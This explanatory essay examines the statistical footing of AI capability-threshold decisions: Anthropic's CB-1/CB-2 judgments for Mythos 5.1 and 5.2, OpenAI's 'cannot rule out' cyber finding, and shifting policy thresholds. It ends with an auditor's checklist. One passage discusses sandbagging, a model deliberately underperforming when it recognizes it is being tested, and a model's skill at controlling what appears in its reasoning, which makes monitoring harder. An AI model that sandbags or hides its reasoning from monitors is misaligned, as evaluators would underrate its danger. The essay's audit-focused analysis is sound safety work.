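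Anthropic's doubt about whether the model passes CB-1 therefore had little to do with sampling error, and no p-value could have settled it.

The DNA screening test has the same problem, though its result was the opposite. To reach even the "low concern" line, a model's DNA designs have to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one pathogen, and only once. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the model is clearly below the score threshold.

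That offers little reassurance, because Anthropic doubts that the scores measure whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader may reject some valid designs and accept some useless ones, and Anthropic plans to retire the test. The line is also very strict, since a model that succeeded with each pathogen 95% of the time would succeed with all ten in a single round only about 60% of the time.

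### Eight attempts against 57 people

In the RNA test, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno Therapeutics has given the task to 57 specialists in machine learning for biology since 2018. Anthropic set two thresholds for the model's average score. The model passes the first if its average beats the 75th percentile of these specialists, and the second if it beats the best of them.

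An auditor can get a rough p-value by counting runs. If a model's typical run were no better than the 75th percentile, each run would have at most an even chance of beating it. Eight out of eight runs above the line would then give a p-value of 1/256, or .004. Seven out of eight would give .035 and six would give .14. (This tests the median run, while Anthropic's rule uses the mean.)

Anthropic plots the individual runs as points but leaves out any run that scored below the median person. Someone who counted only the visible points could conclude that every run did well. There were eight runs, and each one missing from the plot counts as a failure.

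The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. With the 57 people's scores ranked from lowest to highest, the 75th percentile for specialists of this kind could lie anywhere from about the 36th score to the 50th.

Anthropic also notes that one of the eight runs beat the best person on prediction. This compares the best of eight runs with the best of 57 people. If the runs were no different from attempts by eight more specialists from the same pool, there would be a 12% chance that one of the eight had the top score among all 65. The model's overall prediction score, which was above the 90th percentile, better supports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers".

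Anthropic reports two newer measures it has found that separate recent models better, but it rightly applied the score thresholds to the original measures. Switching to whichever measure gave the preferred answer would have made any p-value meaningless.

A smaller p-value would not have changed this decision either. The model passed the first RNA line and the line on another CB-2 test, which involves predicting whether modified shells of a harmless virus will assemble. Anthropic still decided that the model had not reached CB-2, because it regards both tests as early indicators of skills that are necessary but not sufficient for novel weapons.

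### Errors that more questions cannot fix

A p-value accounts only for random sampling error. Other errors can shift a score by more than that, and a larger test does not reduce them.

Contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, pushes scores up. Suppose 30 of the 300 items in the running example had leaked, and a model got all of those right but had a true score of 50% on the rest. It would average 165 correct answers, the result that has a p-value of .047. A larger test would make the mistaken conclusion look more certain. With 3,000 items and the same share leaked, the model would average 1,650 correct answers, for a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. Anthropic says it has high confidence that contamination did not affect its two CB-2 tests, because their sequences are unpublished.

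Weak elicitation, which means not getting a model to show everything it can do, lowers scores. The simplest example is a refusal. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, so it corrects for refusals when it compares models. In the running example, a model that could answer 60% of the items but refused one in five at random would average 48%, and its chance of reaching 165 would fall from 97% to about 1%.

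Anthropic dealt with refusals by taking several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed. That is reasonable, although even this version sometimes refused or underperformed. Readers could miss the use of an earlier snapshot, because Anthropic also writes in its summary that it ran all the evaluations on the final one. These scores are evidence about the released model only if the two versions have similar abilities.

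The time and money allowed for a test also matter. On the RNA test, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Outside reviewers noted that a million tokens cost about $50 at Fable 5.1 prices, far less than a few hours of a specialist's time, and worried that the test understated the model's ability. Anthropic's own results give this concern some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it a larger budget and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. But the reports may have helped more than the budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger budget alone would add.

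A model could also underperform deliberately if it recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic found no instance of this in its monitoring, but it did find that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In a statistical test, a wrong answer counts as a failure of ability whatever its cause. Deliberate errors would therefore make a model look safer, and adding questions would make that result look more certain.

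Finally, the test may not represent the danger. In an evaluation of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, the version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the evaluation appears to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but simulated targets would also have been a weakness if the model had scored below the range. An auditor should therefore check whether a developer questions reassuring results as readily as alarming ones.

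### The handful of experts behind CB-2

No score decides whether a model has reached CB-2, so people have to judge. Anthropic asked experts in biology, chemistry and defense to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and to rate how much it helped, from 0 for nothing beyond a simple web search to 4 for the rare insights of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0.

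Anthropic stresses that no expert has yet given a model a 4. This establishes little when the panel is small. If three chemists all give scores below 4, the formula for zero successes puts the 95% upper bound on the share of similar chemists who would give a 4 at 63%. With ten chemists, the bound is still 26%.

A planning exercise had the same weakness. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and that non-specialists with the model's help largely closed the gap. That may be true, but the exercise was too small to find a significant difference. Even if both specialist teams had outscored the other three, an exact test on the rankings would have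 given a p-value of .10.

The experts' comments were more useful than their ratings. The experts said the model rarely had new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged it, sometimes misreported the findings of published papers, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic concluded that a team would still need scarce experts to catch these mistakes. A detailed account of how a model fails can justify a decision that a median of a few ratings cannot, though the account is harder for an outsider to check.

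Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. They objected that the decision depended too heavily on the subjective views of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Adding experts would narrow the bounds above. An independent assessor with access to the unpublished ratings and transcripts could also find mistakes that the whole panel shared.

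The same difficulty arose with the newer Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results from a similar exercise, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided the model had not reached CB-2.

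A result of 13 out of 16 has a 95% interval from 54% to 96%, but its width is a minor problem. The bigger problems are that the participants were guessing how they would have done without the model, and that nobody had said what share would count as crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by overall impression. He believes this usually leads to good decisions but doubts it will catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

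### An estimate just below the line

Anthropic also has a capability threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach it is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress. In judging Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of that pace that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one.

Shortly before Mowshowitz reviewed Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's decision that this model had not reached the threshold either. METR may not have measured exactly what Anthropic's threshold describes. If it did, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 is weak evidence that the factor is below 2, just as a score of 0.81 is weak evidence that a model is above 0.80. The decision then depends on whether the developer presumes the model is below or above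 the threshold until shown otherwise.

### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

OpenAI used the second presumption for cybersecurity in 2026, when it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next frontier model. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

OpenAI says a model meets the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

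These conditions are hard to turn into a null hypothesis. The first includes the word "many", which OpenAI does not define as a number, so an evaluator would have to choose one before testing. For the second, a single verified attack would show that the model can carry one out at least once, and sampling error would hardly matter. Showing that the model can't would require a long run of failures by people skilled at getting the most out of it.

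"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached". In the reversed test, it means that OpenAI failed to reject the hypothesis that the model was past the threshold. A small or badly designed evaluation makes that result more likely, so readers can infer little about how dangerous a model is from the phrase alone. That result can still justify precautions, because missing a dangerous capability could cause serious harm.

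OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, so passing the threshold did not stop the release. An auditor of that decision also has to examine the safeguards, because a p-value about the model's ability does not measure whether they work.

### Thresholds that change between models

A developer can also reach a different conclusion from the same data by changing the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines its capability thresholds.

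Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that version 3.3 of the policy made CB-2 strictly harder to reach, because a model now has to replace the expertise of world-leading specialists and no other ability counts. He thinks the lack of such a specialist is one of many barriers to a novel weapon, and that a model that lowered several others could be dangerous too. He also complains that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card. If he is right about its effect, a finding that a model "has not reached CB-2" rules out less after the change, and an auditor can't treat decisions under the two versions as if they used the same threshold.

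Anthropic has also changed how it uses the scores. For its strongest models, it now describes the automated tests for chemical and biological risk as necessary but not sufficient, and also uses experts' reports to reach a decision. It has stopped using its older automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place.

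Safeguards no longer follow the thresholds exactly. In June 2026 Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted access to some of the model's biology skills anyway, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. This makes sense if missing a dangerous capability is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, but outsiders have no published rule for when the extra safeguards apply. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. Evaluators would then have narrower claims to test, provided that developers defined the levels numerically in advance.

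### Questions to ask about any declaration

1. Does the developer claim that the model is past a score threshold, that it is past a capability threshold, or only that it can't rule this out?
2. Did the developer choose the score threshold, the main measure and the rule for combining tests before seeing the results? Has it changed the definition of the capability threshold since the last model?
3. How many separate questions, tasks, runs and people are behind each number, and do the charts leave any out?
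4. What is the p-value after allowing for grouped questions, an uncertain human baseline and the number of tests?
5. What null hypothesis and prior does it take to turn that p-value into the claimed level of confidence?
6. How large a leak, grading error or change in software would reverse the result?
7. Which version of the model took the test, how often did it refuse, and did it have the time and tools that a determined attacker would give it?
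8. If the developer cleared the model, how likely was the test to catch a dangerous one?
9. How many experts made the final judgement, how much did they disagree, and did anyone outside the company check their work?
10. What result would have led the developer to the opposite decision?
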